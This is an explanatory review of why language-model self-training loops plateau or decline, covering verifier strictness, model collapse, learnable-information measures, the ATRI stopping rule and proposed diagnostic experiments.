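Accepting only the most accurate answers can increase a model's error, even if the critic has the true values. Sheen and Zhou (2026) show this for linear regression in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*. Their critic accepts a generated outcome only if it is within a set distance of the true value. They consider partial fine-tuning, in which training updates some coefficients and leaves the rest at their imperfect starting values. As the permitted distance shrinks, the error of the updated coefficients first falls and then rises.

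Stricter checking makes the accepted examples more accurate but leaves fewer of them. Once the permitted distance is small, halving it roughly halves the number of accepted examples. If training can update every coefficient, the extra accuracy can outweigh the loss of data. But if some coefficients are frozen, their errors leave noise that stricter checking doesn't remove, and a smaller set of examples averages out less of it.

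A moderate amount of randomness in the generated outcomes can also reduce the error. If there is too little, the critic mostly accepts examples that the model already predicts well. When all the coefficients are updated repeatedly, sufficiently strict checking shrinks the contribution of the starting error by a roughly constant factor each round. Strictness can therefore help or harm, and how closely language models follow the same mathematics remains to be shown.

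### When the data narrow

Repeated training on a model's own output can also reduce variety, a problem called model collapse. Yi and colleagues cite Shumailov and colleagues (2024), who found that training repeatedly on unfiltered output shifted the data and eliminated some types of example. Rare examples are the most likely to disappear. Suppose 1% of a model's solutions use an unusual method, and each round trains on 100 solutions. There is a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that none of the 100 uses it. A model trained only on those solutions would have no examples of the method to learn from.

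Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) argued that collapse isn't inevitable if developers keep the real data. According to Li, Sun and Deng, the damage is greatest when synthetic data gradually replace real data, and mixing in real data each round can reduce it. Unusual solutions in the real data then remain available even if the model stops writing them. But a model can avoid collapse without improving. Yi and colleagues point out that in linear models without a critic, adding more data can keep the error from growing indefinitely, but nothing moves the model closer to the truth.

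A critic's selection can also reduce variety, as with the ornate eulogies. Yi and colleagues cite Ferbach and colleagues, who showed that repeatedly choosing outputs by a fixed reward leaves only those with the highest reward. This fits what Song and colleagues found, that the rate of success within many attempts fell over the rounds.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect. *Ring-Zero* (2026) describes training a model with about a trillion parameters. The share of problems it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts rose early in training and then levelled off, while its accuracy on a single attempt kept climbing. The researchers conclude that training first brought out solutions dormant in the model, then made it produce them more reliably.

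### When new rounds add nothing to learn

Liu and colleagues argue that loops stall because the data stop providing learnable information. By this they mean patterns that a model can discover and reuse, given its size and the computation available to it. To estimate the amount, they add up how much training reduces the model's surprise at each token:

learnable information ≈ total of (surprise before learning − surprise after training)

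Surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives a token. A list of random digits is surprising both before and after training, apart from anything the model memorises, so the model can learn little from it. The model also learns little from the thousandth tank problem, which is barely surprising before or after training. It learns much more from a new type of problem, which is surprising at first and then becomes predictable.

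They tested the measure on the programming tasks from Absolute Zero. Tasks in which the answerer writes a program contained much more learnable information than tasks in which it works out a program's input or output. Over repeated self-play, the amount of learnable information fluctuated sharply instead of growing, while the answerer got worse and the generator's problems became repetitive. The experiments were small and don't establish that the fluctuations caused the decline.

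Liu and colleagues propose retraining the generator and critic as the answerer improves, giving the models more parameters or more time to reason, and searching for outside material that targets the answerer's current weaknesses. They argue that a fixed collection of documents isn't enough, because the answerer eventually learns what it contains. They acknowledge that few researchers have tested the measure, and that a learnable pattern may be useless for the task. For example, a generator could invent a secret code that the answerer learns perfectly without getting better at mathematics.

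Li, Sun and Deng express the role of outside information as a limit on each round. In the notation used earlier, P is the model's parameters and X is the capability it is trying to acquire. If S is a signal from outside the model, such as a critic's verdicts, then

I(P after; X) ≤ I(P before; X) + I(S; X | P before)

The last term is the information about the capability that the signal adds to what the model already contains. It is zero once the model has learned everything it can from a fixed critic. A closed generation–verification gap, convergence to the critic's judgments and a lack of learnable information could therefore be different signs of the same limit.

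*RemoteZero* (2026) tests more directly whether a loop has run out of material. It trains a model on geospatial reasoning. With a fixed set of questions, the model's accuracy had nearly levelled off by the sixth round. When the researchers instead kept doubling the number of questions, accuracy continued to rise. They conclude that the limited questions caused most of the plateau, though the larger sets may also have meant more training.

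### Stopping before the decline

*When Updating Stops Being Learning* introduces ATRI, a method that measures how much each round's data differ from the last and stops the loop when they no longer add much. After each round, the researchers train a small language model, Pythia-160M, on the questions and answers. They then use it to score that round and the next one:

learnable information gain = average surprise of the new round − average surprise of the previous round

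If the averages are 1.5 and 1.2 per token, the gain is 0.3. If the small model fitted the previous round perfectly, the gain would equal

KL divergence between the rounds + entropy of the new round − entropy of the previous round

KL divergence measures how far the new data differ from the old, and entropy measures how varied the data are. The gain is the divergence plus the change in entropy, so it is zero when the two rounds are identical, but also when the divergence is 0.2 and the entropy falls by 0.2. A gain of zero could therefore mean either that the loop has run out of new material or that its data have narrowed. The measure also counts nonsense as a gain if it is unlike the previous round, whereas the measure used by Liu and colleagues counts only what a model can learn.

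R-Zero ran for 15 rounds, starting from Qwen3-4B. The gain reached zero in round 3, and accuracy peaked in round 4. The table shows results from eight attempts at each of 500 math problems.

| Round | Correct on one attempt | Correct at least once in eight | Distinct correct solutions per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.6% | 73.8% | 2.70 |
| 3 | 42.3% | 74.6% | 2.74 |
| 4 | 43.0% | 75.4% | 2.64 |
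| 8 | 38.3% | 68.6% | 2.09 |
| 15 | 28.9% | 55.6% | 1.41 |

The paper dates the decline from round 9, but in round 8 accuracy was already nearly five points below its peak. The number of distinct solutions fell partly because fewer attempts were correct, but the correct solutions also became more alike. About 77% of them were distinct in round 4, compared with 61% in round 15. The model was also becoming less reliable, so the loss of variety didn't come with higher accuracy.

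ATRI stops training when the gain stays below a tenth of its first-round value for two rounds in a row. In all six loops examined, the gain fell below this threshold one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. Stopping by this rule, which doesn't need an answer key, raised average accuracy from 39.01% to 46.32%. Choosing the best round from the test results would have added only another 0.83 points.

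ATRI also gives unusual questions and answers more weight during training. With this weighting and the stopping rule, Qwen3-4B averaged 53.55% on seven mathematics tests, compared with 52.56% for R-Diverse and 48.94% for R-Zero. ATRI scored 50.18% with neither part, 52.49% with only the stopping rule and 51.27% with only the weighting, so most of the benefit came from avoiding the decline. Adding outside examples, chosen partly because they resembled the model's failures, raised the full method's score to 55.67%.

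With the same base model, R-Zero peaked at round 3 in the R-Diverse experiments and at round 4 in the 15-round run. But the R-Diverse experiments averaged seven mathematics tests, whereas the 15-round run used one set of problems and required an exact match with the correct answer. The scoring seems to matter a great deal. In ATRI's main results, the untrained model scored 68.0% on MATH-500, another set of 500 mathematics problems, well above the 15-round run's peak of 43.0%. If exact matching rejected correct answers written in a different form, some of the later decline could come from a change in answer format.

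### Hints instead of a critic's scores

*G-Zero* (2026), which has the same lead author as R-Zero, describes a loop that doesn't use a critic's scores. The generator writes a request and a hint on how to answer it. If the request is for a eulogy, the hint might suggest building the speech around one memory. The answerer responds once with the hint and once without it, and DPO trains it to prefer the response written with the hint. A measure called Hint-δ is used both to reward the generator for writing difficult requests with informative hints and to select which pairs to train on.

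This removes the critic's judgments from the loop but gives much of their influence to the generator's hints. The method assumes that a hint improves the response, much as J-Zero assumes that combining answers to smaller tasks improves the result. If the hint for the tank problem were to ignore the tap, the preferred answer could be 30 minutes. Progress should also slow once the answerer does what the hints suggest without seeing them, because its responses with and without a hint will then be similar.

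### How to tell the explanations apart

The explanations predict different things about a loop that has levelled off, and different ways to get it moving again.

| Explanation | What researchers should find | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| The generation–verification gap has closed | Accepted answers are no more accurate than the rest | A better critic, with the same questions |
| The model has converged to the critic's beliefs | Different starting models end at a similar level | A critic with different errors |
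| The data have narrowed | Rare correct solutions disappear | Restoring real or earlier data |
| Rounds add no learnable information | Further training makes the new data little more predictable | New kinds of question, with the same critic |

The results point to different causes in different loops. J-Zero stopped improving with a frozen critic but kept improving with one that learned, which suggests that the frozen critic was the limit. RemoteZero kept improving when it received more questions, so its limit seems to have been the supply of questions. ATRI's outside examples could have helped by restoring variety or by adding new information, and the result doesn't show which.

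A stronger test would make several copies of one loop at the point where it levels off and continue training them. One copy would get a better critic, another would get new questions, a third would get back its earlier data, and a fourth would continue unchanged. All would train for the same number of steps, and researchers would measure each copy's accuracy against an answer key kept out of the loop.

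Testing whether models converge to the critic's beliefs requires a separate experiment that trains a weak model and a strong one under the same frozen critic. The strong model should start more accurate than the critic. If the weak model improves while the strong one declines towards the same level, and the strong one keeps improving when an answer key replaces the critic, the critic's beliefs would be the most likely cause of the decline.
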